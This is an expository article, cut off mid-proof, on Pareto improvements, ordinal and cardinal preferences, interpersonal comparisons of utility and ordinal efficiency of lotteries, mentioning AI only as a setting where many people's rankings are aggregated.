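# Pareto improvements, ordinal preferences and the aggregation of stakeholder preferences in AI systems

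## What is a Pareto improvement, and what makes one weak?

A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one person prefers and that makes nobody worse off. The idea comes from welfare economics, which compares states of a society by how well they serve its members, and is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist. A group can use it to call one option better than another without deciding whose interests count for more. For example, if a new bus timetable suits some passengers better than the old one and the rest just as well, nobody has to weigh one passenger's interests against another's before adopting it.

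Economists apply the idea to taxes and trade, and voting theorists apply it to elections. AI developers encounter it when they train a model on many people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Those judgements are rankings that often conflict, and the developer has to produce a single system from them. The stakeholders in such a decision are the people or groups whose preferences it has to take into account.

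### Rankings, scales and comparisons between people

Someone who ranks tea above coffee prefers tea, or strictly prefers it, where "strictly" rules out a tie. Someone who finds the two equally good is indifferent between them. Weak preference covers both cases, so a person who weakly prefers tea to coffee finds tea at least as good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) writes x Rᵢ y for "person i weakly prefers x to y" and x Pᵢ y for the strict version. The notation is part of the framework of Kenneth Arrow, the American economist who founded the modern theory of combining rankings. Arrow assumed that each person can compare any two options and that weak preferences are transitive, so a person who weakly prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also weakly prefers tea to water. Theorists call such a ranking a weak ordering because it may contain ties.

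An ordinal preference only ranks the options. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking just as well as 100, 2 and 1. On a cardinal utility scale, the sizes of the gaps also have meaning. If tea scores 10, coffee 6 and water 5, the step from coffee to tea is worth four times as much to this person as the step from water to coffee. Doubling every number, or adding 7 to each, doesn't change that ratio.

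A cardinal scale for each person still does not show how two people compare, because anyone may rescale the numbers in this way. "Ana gains more from the tea than Ben loses by giving it up" is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that sets one person's welfare, gain or loss against another's. Suppose Ana's gain is 4 on her scale and Ben's loss is 5 on his. Doubling all of Ana's numbers describes her equally well, but it raises her gain to 8, which is now larger than Ben's loss. Somebody has to decide how many units on Ana's scale equal one unit on Ben's, and information about each person separately cannot settle that.

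### Three people and four options

Three colleagues are deciding how to run a shared office. Their options are the status quo, S, and three proposals, W, X and Y.

| | Best | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | W | X | S |
| Ben | Y | W | X and S, tied | |
| Chloe | W | X and S, tied | Y | |

All three rank W above S, so moving from S to W is a strict Pareto improvement. Moving from S to X is still a Pareto improvement, because Ana prefers X and Ben and Chloe are indifferent. Moving from S to Y is not a Pareto improvement, however much Ana and Ben would gain, because Y is their first choice but Chloe's last.

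In Arrow's notation, a change from x to y is a Pareto improvement if y Rᵢ x for every person i and y Pᵢ x for at least one of them. Textbooks often state the same condition as a comparison between two states of affairs. In CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, an allocation that meets this condition relative to another "Pareto dominates" it. "Worse off" here means only that a person gets an option lower in their own ranking, and the table contains only rankings.

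### Three ideas under one name

Pareto's name attaches to a relation, to a property and to a demand, and writers slide between them easily.

A Pareto improvement is a relation between two options. Whether moving from S to X is one depends only on how Ana, Ben and Chloe each rank S and X, regardless of what other options are available.

An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option is a Pareto improvement on it, so this depends on what the other options are. With all four options available, W is Pareto-optimal, because moving to Y hurts Chloe and moving to X or S hurts everybody. Y is also Pareto-optimal, because every move away from it hurts Ana and Ben. X and S are not, because all three people prefer W to either of them. If W is removed, X becomes Pareto-optimal even though nobody's ranking has changed, because the only remaining moves are to S, which hurts Ana, and to Y, which hurts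 Chloe.

A Pareto improvement can end at an option that is not Pareto-optimal, as the move from S to X does when W is available. The move from S to Y ends at a Pareto-optimal option, but it is not a Pareto improvement because it makes Chloe worse off. Showing that a policy's result is Pareto-optimal therefore does not show that the policy harmed no one.

A Pareto principle is a requirement on a social ranking, the single ranking that a voting rule, a planner or a trained system produces from everyone's separate rankings. The weak Pareto principle, which is the version in Arrow's theorem, requires the social ranking to put x above y if everyone strictly prefers x to y. The strong Pareto principle also requires this when some people are indifferent, as long as someone prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. For the office, the weak principle puts W above both X and S, and the strong principle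 also puts X above S. Neither principle determines where Y ranks, because people disagree in every comparison that involves it.

A simple voting rule shows the difference between the weak and strong principles. The rule ranks one option above another if more than half of the voters strictly prefer it, and otherwise ranks the two equally. All three voters prefer W to X and to S, so the rule ranks W above both, as the weak principle requires. Only one voter prefers X to S and the other two are indifferent, so the rule ranks X and S equally, which violates the strong principle. The rule also ranks Y first, because two of the three voters prefer it to each of the other options. Chloe would need other grounds to object to this, because neither principle rules it out.

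### What "weak" means in each case

A "weak Pareto improvement" usually means one that allows for indifference. Some authors also use the label for strict improvements, because a change everybody prefers harms nobody. Others reserve it for changes that leave somebody no better or worse off. It is clearer to call the move from S to X an improvement with indifferent parties, which distinguishes those who gain from those who do not.

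An option is weakly Pareto-optimal if no strict improvement on it is available. Every Pareto-optimal option meets this condition, and so do some others. For example, when W is unavailable, S is weakly Pareto-optimal because there is no remaining option that all three people prefer to it. But S is not Pareto-optimal, because X would benefit Ana without making Ben or Chloe worse off. Someone who accepts only strict improvements would have to stay at S.

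The weak principle is weak because it constrains a social ranking in fewer cases. This is the easiest of the three to get wrong, since the weak principle concerns strict improvements. A committee that adopts it must rank W above S but can rank S and X in any order, even S above X, although many authors would call the move from S to X a weak improvement.

### From adding satisfactions to comparing rankings

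The older way to judge a change was to add up its effects. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985) traces this approach to Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians, who treated a society's happiness as the sum of its members' happiness. Computing that sum requires comparing one person's happiness with another's.

The rival criterion first appeared in the work of a utilitarian. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) imagined Robinson Crusoe bargaining with Friday over wages and labour. Starting from a contract picked at random, the two can usually find a change that suits them both. But some contracts cannot be changed with the consent of both, and these form what Edgeworth called the contract curve. At one end of the usable part of the curve, Crusoe gains but Friday does no better than he would with no contract, and "would as soon be off with the bargain".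 The idea therefore included improvements that leave one party indifferent from the beginning. Each man prefers settlements closer to the end of the curve that favours him, and Edgeworth thought the choice among them arbitrary unless someone arbitrated.

Pareto reached the idea after colleagues objected to an earlier proof. He favoured free trade and hoped to show that free competition served society best. According to Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, his first attempt, in 1894, summed everyone's "ophelimity", Pareto's word for the power of a thing to satisfy a person's desires. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that the ophelimities of different people are different in kind and do not add. Pareto then reworked the argument person by person. If a change raises everybody's ophelimity, society certainly gains; if it lowers everybody's,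 society loses. For the mixed cases he needed some quantity that he could legitimately add, and in a dispute of 1902 with the mathematician Gaetano Scorza he gave the condition for a social maximum its definitive form:

dΦ₁/φ₁ₐ + dΦ₂/φ₂ₐ + … = 0

Here dΦ₁ is the change in the first person's total ophelimity, and φ₁ₐ is the ophelimity which that same person would get from a little more of some good a. Dividing one by the other turns a change in satisfaction into an amount of the good, say kilograms of wheat. Pareto could add kilograms across people where he could not add satisfactions. (Whether a surplus of wheat shows that society is better off when some of its members have lost is a harder question, and economists returned to it in the 1930s.)

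In his 1906 *Manual*, Pareto defined the maximum as a position from which any small change raises the ophelimity of some people and lowers that of others. By then the criterion no longer supported the politics that had led him to it. He concluded that pure economics could not show whether private property with free competition or a collectivist economy was the better way to reach the maximum. Mornati adds that Pareto allowed interpersonal comparisons again in his sociology, as weights that individuals and governments assign to one another's welfare.

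Edgeworth and Pareto worded the idea differently, as Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2025) show in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*. Edgeworth requires each person's utility to be as high as it can be while the utility of the others stays constant or does not decrease. Pareto's sentence of 1902 describes a point from which no exchange can increase the ophelimity of both individuals. Heo and colleagues treat the two as equivalent whenever each person can compare every pair of options, but Pareto's sentence, read literally, describes only weak optimality. With W unavailable, S meets Pareto's definition because no move from it benefits all three of Ana, Ben and Chloe, but it fails Edgeworth's because moving to X would benefit at least one of them and harm none. The two definitions mostly agree for the barter of divisible goods that Pareto had in mind, since a person who gains can give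 a little of the gain to someone who would otherwise be indifferent, which isn't possible with the four fixed options here.

In the decades after Pareto, economists stopped assuming that utility measures satisfaction. In d'Aspremont's account, utility numbers came to represent a person's ranking of options, which reflected what the person would choose. It no longer mattered whether someone chose from pleasure or duty, as long as their choices were consistent. The conditions for Pareto optimality still applied after this change because they had never required comparisons between people.

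The best-known case against such comparisons is in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), by the British economist Lionel Robbins. Robbins criticized a standard argument for redistribution, which holds that people value an additional pound less as their income rises, so a pound means less to the rich than to the poor, and transfers from rich to poor therefore raise total utility. He accepted the premise for a single person but rejected the step from one person to another. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking will not help if A and B each claim the greater satisfaction, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Robbins concluded that the comparison is "essentially normative" and has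 no place in pure science.

Robbins granted that people compare satisfactions every day, and he was content to assume equal capacities for satisfaction as a convenient convention. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a reprint of a comment he published in 1938, he described the practical implications of the disagreement as very slender. Arrow went further and held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* links to the influence of Pareto, Robbins and John Hicks. Against both positions, d'Aspremont cites the economist Ian Little, who argued that such comparisons rest on observation or introspection. If Little is right, a comparison can serve an ethical purpose and still have empirical content. Robbins's example shows that two people's reports cannot settle the matter by themselves,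 but it does not show that no evidence bears on it.

Economists nevertheless moved in Robbins's direction. Scarantino, in *Values in Economic Science*, dates the birth of the "new welfare economics" to 1939 and counts the removal of interpersonal comparisons among its central innovations. But the new school kept Pareto's criterion and went on recommending policies, whereas Robbins wanted economics separate from ethics altogether. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, argues that this separation clashed with the school's basic assumptions. In the office example, Robbins thought science could establish facts such as Ana's preference for X over S and Ben and Chloe's indifference, but the claim that the office ought therefore to rank X above S is a value judgement. Arrow thought that hardly anyone would dispute such a judgement, except perhaps on "a philosophy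 of systematically denying people whatever they want".

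## Can a Pareto improvement be recognised from rankings alone?

Rankings alone are enough to recognise a Pareto improvement if each option is a single known outcome. The test only requires knowing whether each person ranks the new option above, below or level with the old one. The change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person ranks the new option higher and no one ranks it lower, however large or small the gains are.

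The office example shows why size has no effect. The numbers below fit the three colleagues' rankings.

| | S | X | W | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

Moving from S to X adds 2 to Ana's utility and changes nothing for Ben or Chloe, so it is a Pareto improvement. Replacing Ana's four numbers with 1, 1.1, 8 and 1,000 preserves her ranking. Her gain from the move shrinks from 2 to 0.1, but it is still a gain, so the move is still a Pareto improvement.

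Let Uᵢ(x) be person i's utility from option x. A change from x to y is a Pareto improvement if Uᵢ(y) ≥ Uᵢ(x) for every person and Uᵢ(y) > Uᵢ(x) for at least one. Suppose we replace each Uᵢ with φᵢ(Uᵢ), where φᵢ is any strictly increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. The function may differ from person to person. Because φᵢ is strictly increasing, φᵢ(Uᵢ(y)) ≥ φᵢ(Uᵢ(x)) exactly when Uᵢ(y) ≥ Uᵢ(x), and the same is true of the strict inequality. A change is therefore a Pareto improvement after the replacement if and only if it was one before. Any two sets of utilities that represent the same ranking differ only by such a function, so each person's ranking is enough to determine whether a change is a Pareto improvement.

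In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) use the same fact about inequalities to explain what we can learn from rankings. Each inequality has the same person's numbers on both sides, so Ana's numbers are never compared with Ben's. D'Aspremont therefore counts the Pareto conditions as purely ordinal.

### What a sum or a minimum needs

The economist Amartya Sen turned this kind of argument into a general method in 1970. Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that Sen based social judgements on utility numbers instead of rankings alone, and then specified which sets of numbers carry the same information. A rule that respects this must produce the same social ranking from every set that carries the same information. If only rankings are meaningful, any increasing transformation can be applied to each person's numbers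 separately without changing the information. The Pareto test is one of the few rules that still meet the requirement in this case.

Rankings alone are not enough to apply the utilitarian sum or maximin, a version of the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle that ranks options by the utility of whoever is worst off. The next table shows both rules applied to W and Y, first with the original numbers and then with three changes to them that leave everyone's ranking the same.

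| Alteration | Sum for W | Sum for Y | Lowest in W | Lowest in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Multiply Ana's numbers by 5 | 55 | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Add 20 to Chloe's numbers | 43 | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| Square everyone's numbers | 181 | 200 | 36 | 0 |

Multiplying Ana's numbers by five changes the option with the larger sum from W to Y, because her gain from Y becomes larger relative to Chloe's loss. Comparing sums therefore requires a common unit, but it doesn't require knowing which of them is better off to begin with, because adding 20 to Chloe's numbers raises the sums for W and Y equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ranking by sum stays the same when each person's utility Uᵢ is replaced by aUᵢ + bᵢ, where a is the same positive number for everyone but bᵢ can differ.

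Adding 20 to Chloe's numbers changes the maximin result, because she goes from the worst-off person under Y to the best-off. Maximin requires comparing levels between people, such as whether Chloe under Y is worse off than Ben under W. It does not require comparable units, and applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's numbers does not change its result. Squaring is one such transformation here, because none of the numbers is negative. Under all of these changes, neither W nor Y is a Pareto improvement on the other.

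Roberts shows that an ordering of gains and losses across people can be too little information for a utilitarian to compare two options. In a move from W to Y, Chloe loses 9, Ben gains 4 and Ana gains 2, so the sum falls. If Chloe lost 5 instead, the ordering of the three changes by size would be the same, but the sum would rise. To distinguish these cases, the utilitarian needs information about other options, which can be used to measure the gains and losses between W and Y.

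Measuring how strongly each person feels, without comparing people, does not help either. Suppose we cube Ana's utilities for S and X, changing them from 1 and 3 to 1 and 27. The straight-line formula 13u − 12 gives the same pair. A straight line can reproduce the effect of any increasing transformation on two numbers. So if a rule considers two options at a time and its verdicts stay the same under every rescaling of each person's cardinal scale, they must also stay the same under every increasing transformation. The size of a gap between two utilities is meaningful only relative to another gap on the same person's scale, which requires a third option. Asking people for scores out of ten instead of rankings would therefore add nothing to the Pareto verdict if the rankings already gave the right signs.

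Roberts also describes a cautious utilitarian who judges options by the sum of people's utilities, knows only how each person ranks the options, and places one option above another only when its sum is certain to be higher. This utilitarian can rank only the options that the Pareto test can compare. If a change makes even one person worse off, that person's utility could be scaled so that the loss outweighs everyone else's gains, and the rankings don't rule out that scale.

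The same feature means the test doesn't account for distribution. The move from S to X passes whether Ana is the best-paid or the worst-paid person in the office. Sen (1999) stresses this limitation in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, in his account of the welfare economics of the 1940s.

### Who is affected, and compared with what?

A set of rankings does not show whether anyone affected has been left out. Suppose the move from S to W looks like a strict Pareto improvement, but nobody asked Dev, who cleans the office in the evenings and prefers S to W. One loser is enough to rule out a Pareto improvement, however many other people are added, but confirming one requires the rankings of everyone affected. Sen makes a related point about elections. People who do not vote get no direct representation in the result, and he cites the low turnout of African Americans in the United States as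 a case where a group's interests suffer.

The list is harder to draw up when the options differ in who will exist. A person who would be born under only one of two policies has no ranking of the two to report. Theorists usually use numbers to compare such options. One method in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, critical-level utilitarianism, needs much more than rankings because it subtracts a fixed amount from the welfare of each person who would exist and adds up the results.

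The test also needs a baseline, the option against which gains and losses are measured. W is better than S for all three colleagues. But suppose they have already agreed to adopt Y next month. Compared with Y, W is worse for Ana and Ben. Their rankings are the same in both cases and don't show which option is the baseline. People who disagree about whether a change harms anyone may be using different baselines.

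### Twenty reports, each 95% reliable

Each sign also has to be correct, which is harder to achieve as the group grows. Suppose 20 people each report whether a change suits them, each report is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 signs are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 people it is about 0.6%. For a 95% chance that all 20 signs are right, each report would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

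A change can be judged correctly even if someone misreports how it affects them. If a person who gains reports indifference, the change still passes as long as someone else reports a gain. People may also report small losses as indifference, which is more serious because a harmful change can then pass. Suppose each report has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and every error reverses a gain or a loss. A change that benefits all 20 people then fails about 64% of the time, because one mistaken report is enough to block it. A change that benefits 19 and harms one passes only if the loser's report is wrong and the other 19 are right, which happens about 1.9% of the time.

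So the test mostly errs by rejecting real improvements. But most of the proposals that pass could still not be real improvements, because proposals that benefit everyone may be rare. Suppose every proposal either benefits all 20 people or harms exactly one of them. If fewer than one in twenty benefits them all, most of the proposals that pass will harm someone.

People's errors may not be independent, because all 20 may rely on the same misleading description. In the extreme case, all 20 rankings are right 95% of the time and all wrong the other 5%. Whenever they are wrong, a change that hurts everyone passes unanimously.

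Repeating the question reduces errors from careless slips. If each person answers three times and the majority answer counts, a 95% reliable report becomes about 99.3% reliable, and the chance that all 20 signs are correct rises to about 86%. This assumes that a person's mistakes are independent each time, which will not be true of someone who misunderstands the options.

For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 1,227 participants who passed attention checks compared pairs of hypothetical kidney patients over up to five sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session to test how stable people's answers were. Answers to two of these pairs were relatively more stable than answers to the other four. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes an earlier, similar study, which swapped the patients from left to right and shuffled their features so that fewer participants would notice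 a repeat. Both studies collected moral judgements about strangers, so they give no error rate for people judging their own interests. They do suggest that reliability depends on the question, so a single figure such as 95% is too simple. An answer that changes between sessions need not be a mistake, because the person may have changed their mind.

### When someone cannot rank the options

So far everyone has been able to compare every pair of options, as Arrow assumed, but real people sometimes cannot. Ben might find that X gives him a quieter desk and S a shorter walk, and have no idea which matters more to him. This differs from indifference, because if Ben were indifferent between X and S, any small extra he likes, such as free coffee with X, would make him prefer X. If he cannot compare them, adding the coffee may well not change that.

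A missing answer is a different case, because Ben may have a clear preference that nobody recorded. His silence is poor evidence of which case applies. Sen notes that voting for, voting against and abstaining do not correspond exactly to preferring, dispreferring and being indifferent.

A Pareto improvement requires everyone to find the new option at least as good as the old one. Someone who is indifferent between the two meets this condition, but someone who cannot compare them does not, even though they have not reported a loss. One such person is enough to prevent a change from counting as a Pareto improvement, however strongly everyone else prefers it.

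Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, argue that the usual Pareto principle overlooks a kind of agreement. Suppose Ana prefers X to S while Ben and Chloe reserve judgement. They do not all think X is at least as good as S, but none of them thinks S is at least as good as X. Under Kurata and Nakamura's proposed principle, Pareto*, if nobody finds x at least as good as y, the social ranking must not put x at least as high as y. It does not require society to prefer y, because society may reserve judgement too.

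When everyone can rank every pair, "nobody finds x at least as good as y" means that everyone strictly prefers y to x, so Pareto* covers the same cases as the weak Pareto principle. When some people cannot rank a pair, it matters why they express no preference. In the table, we assume that Ana prefers X to S.

| Ben and Chloe on X and S | Is moving to X a Pareto improvement? | What Pareto* requires |
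|---|---|---|
| Both indifferent | Yes | Nothing |
| Neither can compare them | No | S must not rank at least as high as X |
| Ben indifferent, Chloe cannot compare them | No | Nothing |
| Neither has answered | Unknown | Unknown |

Neither principle favours X when Ben is indifferent and Chloe cannot compare the options, even though nobody has objected to X. X fails the ordinary test because Chloe does not find it at least as good as S, and it fails Pareto* because Ben finds S at least as good as X.

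Kurata and Nakamura model an undecided person as someone with several utility functions. Ben might have one that gives more weight to quiet and another that gives more weight to a short walk. He finds one option at least as good as another only if all his functions agree. The model covers lotteries (options with uncertain outcomes), and each function ranks them by its average value. Society also has a set of functions. The main theorem assumes that there is some pair of outcomes that every function of every person ranks the same way. Pareto* then holds exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each person, society's set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.

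Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had earlier shown that the ordinary Pareto principle works in the opposite direction. It requires each of society's functions to be a weighted sum of some combination of individual functions, but it allows a planner to leave combinations out. Under that principle alone, a planner could settle Ben's doubts for him by keeping only the function that favours quiet, which Pareto* forbids. If all the individuals have the same set of functions, the two principles together force society to have that set too. The theorem does not specify the weights, so it leaves open how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

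The principle becomes problematic when people are also unsure of the probabilities. The companion paper *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reports a severe impossibility result for combining people's tastes in this case, even when they all share the same set of beliefs.

Pareto* can also rule out a complete social ranking. If nobody can compare x with y, then nobody finds either at least as good as the other, so society must leave the pair unranked. Any procedure that ranks every pair, including one that gives each option a single score, therefore violates Pareto* if there is even one pair that nobody can compare. A committee facing such a pair can still pick an option, but it cannot justify the choice by saying that the option ranks at least as high as the alternative.

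## Does the test still work when outcomes are uncertain or come in bundles?

The Pareto test still works for lotteries and bundles, but it settles fewer cases. A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes with known probabilities, and a bundle is a set of items that one person receives together. How someone ranks single outcomes or items often doesn't determine which lottery or bundle they prefer. These rankings can therefore confirm a Pareto improvement only if the change is a Pareto improvement under all preferences consistent with them.

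Ana, for example, ranks the office options Y, W, X, S, but this doesn't show whether she would give up W for a coin toss between Y and S. Her ranking fits utilities of 10, 8, 3 and 1, but it also fits 10, 4, 3 and 1. The toss has an expected utility of 5.5 in both cases, so she would keep W in the first case and take the toss in the second.

### Dividing three items

Alice and George are dividing three items. Alice ranks them x, y, z and George ranks them x, z, y. Each values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. Alice now has x, and George has y and z. The table shows two sets of values that fit the rankings, and what happens under each if Alice and George swap bundles.

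| Alice's values for x, y, z | George's values for x, y, z | Worth now | Worth after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 6 | 7, 1, 2 | Alice 8, George 3 | Alice 13, George 7 |
| 12, 4, 2 | 6, 3, 4 | Alice 12, George 7 | Alice 6, George 6 |

With the values in the upper row, the swap is a strict Pareto improvement. With the values in the lower row, the present allocation is Pareto-optimal. Alice can gain only by keeping x and taking something from George, because x is worth 12 to her and y and z together are worth 6. Dividing the items into shares doesn't help either. If Alice gives George a share r of x, she loses 12r and needs a share 3r of y or 6r of z to make up for it. George gains 6r from the share of x but loses 9r if he gives up the share of y, or 24r if he gives up the share of z.

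For other allocations, the item rankings are enough to tell whether a Pareto improvement exists. Suppose Alice has z, and George has x and y. They rank y and z in opposite ways, so exchanging y for z benefits both of them whatever the values are. Now suppose Alice has x and y, George has z, and the items are indivisible. For any positive values that fit the rankings, the only other bundle Alice would find at least as good is all three items, which would leave George with nothing, so this allocation is Pareto-optimal.

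### Stochastic dominance

One lottery stochastically dominates another for a given ranking if it gives at least as high a chance of each option or a better one, and a higher chance for at least one option. For a person who ranks a above b and b above c, a lottery can be written as its chances of a, b and c.

| Lottery | Chance of a | Chance of a or b |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
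| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The lottery (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) dominates (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) because it gives a higher chance of *a* and the same chance of *a* or *b*. The lottery (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) gives a higher chance of *a* than (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) but a lower chance of *a* or *b*, so neither dominates the other.

Dominance matters because of its link to expected utility, the average of a person's utilities weighted by the probabilities. In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a person's choices between lotteries fix a cardinal scale, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility on that scale. For lotteries p and q over three outcomes, the difference in expected utility is

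[p(a) − q(a)] × [u(a) − u(b)] + [p(a or b) − q(a or b)] × [u(b) − u(c)]

Both utility gaps are positive for anyone with this ranking. If p dominates q, neither probability difference is negative and at least one is positive, so p has the higher expected utility whatever the sizes of the gaps. If either probability difference is negative, a large enough utility gap multiplying it can make the expression negative. One lottery therefore dominates another exactly when it has the higher expected utility on every utility scale that fits the ranking.

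The expected utility of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) minus that of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) is 0.3 times the utility gap between a and b, minus 0.2 times the gap between b and c. If a, b and c have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the expected utilities are 0.55 and 0.50, which favours (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If b's utility is 0.9 instead, they are 0.59 and 0.74, which favours (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). With a at 1 and c at 0, the preference reverses as b's utility rises past 0.6.

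Dominance can be informative even if people do not maximise expected utility. Heo and colleagues require only that each person prefers a lottery to any other it dominates, and they note that some preferences outside the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory meet this condition. The comparison does assume that everyone accepts the same probabilities, since people who disagree about the probabilities can agree on a choice for incompatible reasons.

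Even a small risk can make it impossible to tell from rankings alone whether a change is a Pareto improvement. Suppose the three colleagues compare X for certain with a lottery that gives W with probability 90% and Y with probability 10%. Ana and Ben prefer both W and Y to X, so they gain whatever happens. Chloe ranks W first and Y last. With her earlier utilities of 9 for W, 5 for X and 0 for Y, the lottery is worth 8.1 to her, and replacing X with it is a strict Pareto improvement. If W were worth only 5.1 to her, her ranking would be the same, but the lottery would be worth 4.59 and she would lose. Her ranking would still be insufficient if the chance of Y were 1%, because W could be only slightly better than X for her.

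### Ordinal efficiency, before and after the draw

*An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010) applies the Pareto test to lotteries. A lottery L′ ordinally dominates L if, for every person and every option, the chance of getting that option or one the person ranks higher is at least as high under L′ as under L, and it is higher for at least one person and one option. Replacing L with L′ is then a Pareto improvement for every set of utilities that fits the rankings, although some people may be indifferent. A lottery is ordinally efficient if no other lottery ordinally dominates it.

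Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin introduced ordinal efficiency in 2001 for the random assignment problem, in which n people each receive one of n objects by lottery. The definition also applies to a group choosing one outcome for everybody. Ordinal efficiency is stricter than requiring every outcome the lottery can produce to be Pareto-optimal.

Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, illustrate the difference with three people and six outcomes.

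| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, x, b, y, c, z |
| 2 | b, z, c, x, a, y |
| 3 | c, y, a, z, b, x |

For any two of these six outcomes, somebody prefers the first and somebody else prefers the second, so all six are Pareto-optimal. But a lottery that gives x, y and z a one-third chance each gives every person an equal chance of their second, fourth or sixth choice. An equal lottery over a, b and c gives every person an equal chance of their first, third or fifth choice, so it dominates the first lottery for all three people.

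No other outcome is a Pareto improvement on x, y or z, whichever the draw produces. If it produces x, for example, moving to a would suit persons 1 and 3 but harm person 2. The group could have made an improvement that everyone wanted before the draw took place, but no such improvement is available afterwards. Economists call the standard applied before the draw ex-ante efficiency and the one applied after it ex-post efficiency. Every ordinally efficient lottery is also ex-post efficient, because if a lottery gave any probability to a dominated outcome, moving that probability to the outcome that dominates it would improve the lottery.

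A reasonable compromise can cause this kind of waste. In another example from Echenique and colleagues, five people approve or disapprove of each of four outcomes and care only about getting one they approve of.

| Outcome | Approved by |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 3, 4 |
| b | 2, 5 |
| c | 1, 5 |
| d | 2, 3 |

Choosing either c or d for certain is efficient. Suppose the supporters of c and the supporters of d agree to toss a coin between the two. Persons 1, 2, 3 and 5 then each have a 50% chance of an outcome they approve of, and person 4 has no chance. Tossing the coin between a and b instead is an improvement with indifferent parties, because it raises person 4's chance from zero to 50% and leaves everyone else's at 50%.

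The example also shows a weakness in random serial dictatorship, a common procedure in which people take turns in a random order, each narrowing the choice to the remaining outcomes they like best. If person 2 goes first and person 3 second, the result is d. If person 1 goes first and person 5 second, the result is c. Each of these openings has a one-in-twenty chance. Taking five percentage points of probability from each of c and d and adding five to each of a and b would therefore help person 4 and harm nobody. *Fairness in the Assignment Problem with Uncertain Priorities* (2023) also gives random serial dictatorship as an example of a natural procedure that is Pareto efficient but not ordinally efficient. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that no random assignment procedure can be fair, ordinally efficient and proof against misreporting all at once.

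The two standards coincide for some sets of rankings. Echenique and colleagues show that this happens exactly when an equal lottery over all the Pareto-optimal outcomes is ordinally efficient. They also cite Mihai Manea's result that, in random assignment, the share of such sets approaches zero as the numbers of people and objects grow.

### The theorems of McLennan and Carroll

An ordinally efficient lottery might still seem hard to defend, because there may be no single set of utilities that justifies it against every rival lottery. Each rival fails to be a Pareto improvement under some utilities that fit the rankings, but those utilities could differ from one rival to the next.

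Andrew McLennan proved in 2002 that, in random assignment, every ordinally efficient lottery is Pareto-optimal among all lotteries for at least one set of utilities consistent with everyone's ranking. This confirmed a conjecture of Bogomolnaia and Moulin. Carroll extended the result to other kinds of partial information. For example, a planner might know only each student's top few schools, or might also know how people chose between some pairs of lotteries.

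In Carroll's version, a planner knows that person i's utility function belongs to some set Uᵢ. A lottery is undominated if no other lottery is a Pareto improvement on it for every choice of functions from these sets. The theorem requires a finite number of outcomes, and each Uᵢ must have three properties:

- It contains at least one function.
- It is convex, so a weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set.
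- It is relatively open, so a small enough change to a function, in any direction in which the set extends, stays inside the set.

If L is undominated, there are functions uᵢ in the sets and positive weights λᵢ for which L maximises λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ among all lotteries. The set of functions that fit a given ranking meets the conditions, because averaging two of them preserves the ranking, and a small change that keeps the ties also preserves every strict preference. McLennan's theorem is therefore a special case of this result.

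In the six-outcome example, suppose each person's utilities are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst. Outcomes a, b and c then each total 12, while x, y and z each total 9. The equal lottery over a, b and c uses only outcomes with the highest total, so it is ordinally efficient. No utilities that fit these rankings could give x, y and z all the highest total, because each person's utilities for a, b and c always add up to more than their utilities for x, y and z.

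The weighted sum resembles the one in Harsanyi's theorem on utilitarianism, but here the utilities and weights are chosen to fit a given lottery, so their existence is no evidence that they describe anyone's welfare.

Carroll's proof is geometric. With m outcomes, a lottery is a list of m probabilities and a utility function is a list of m numbers, so both are points in the same m-dimensional space. Let U be the set of all positively weighted sums of functions from the sets Uᵢ, and let W be the set of utility functions for which L is a best lottery. The theorem holds if U and W share a point.

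Suppose they do not. A hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in m dimensions, then separates them. This gives a direction in which utility never rises according to any function in U and never falls according to any function in W. Starting from L, move the opposite way. There are two possibilities:

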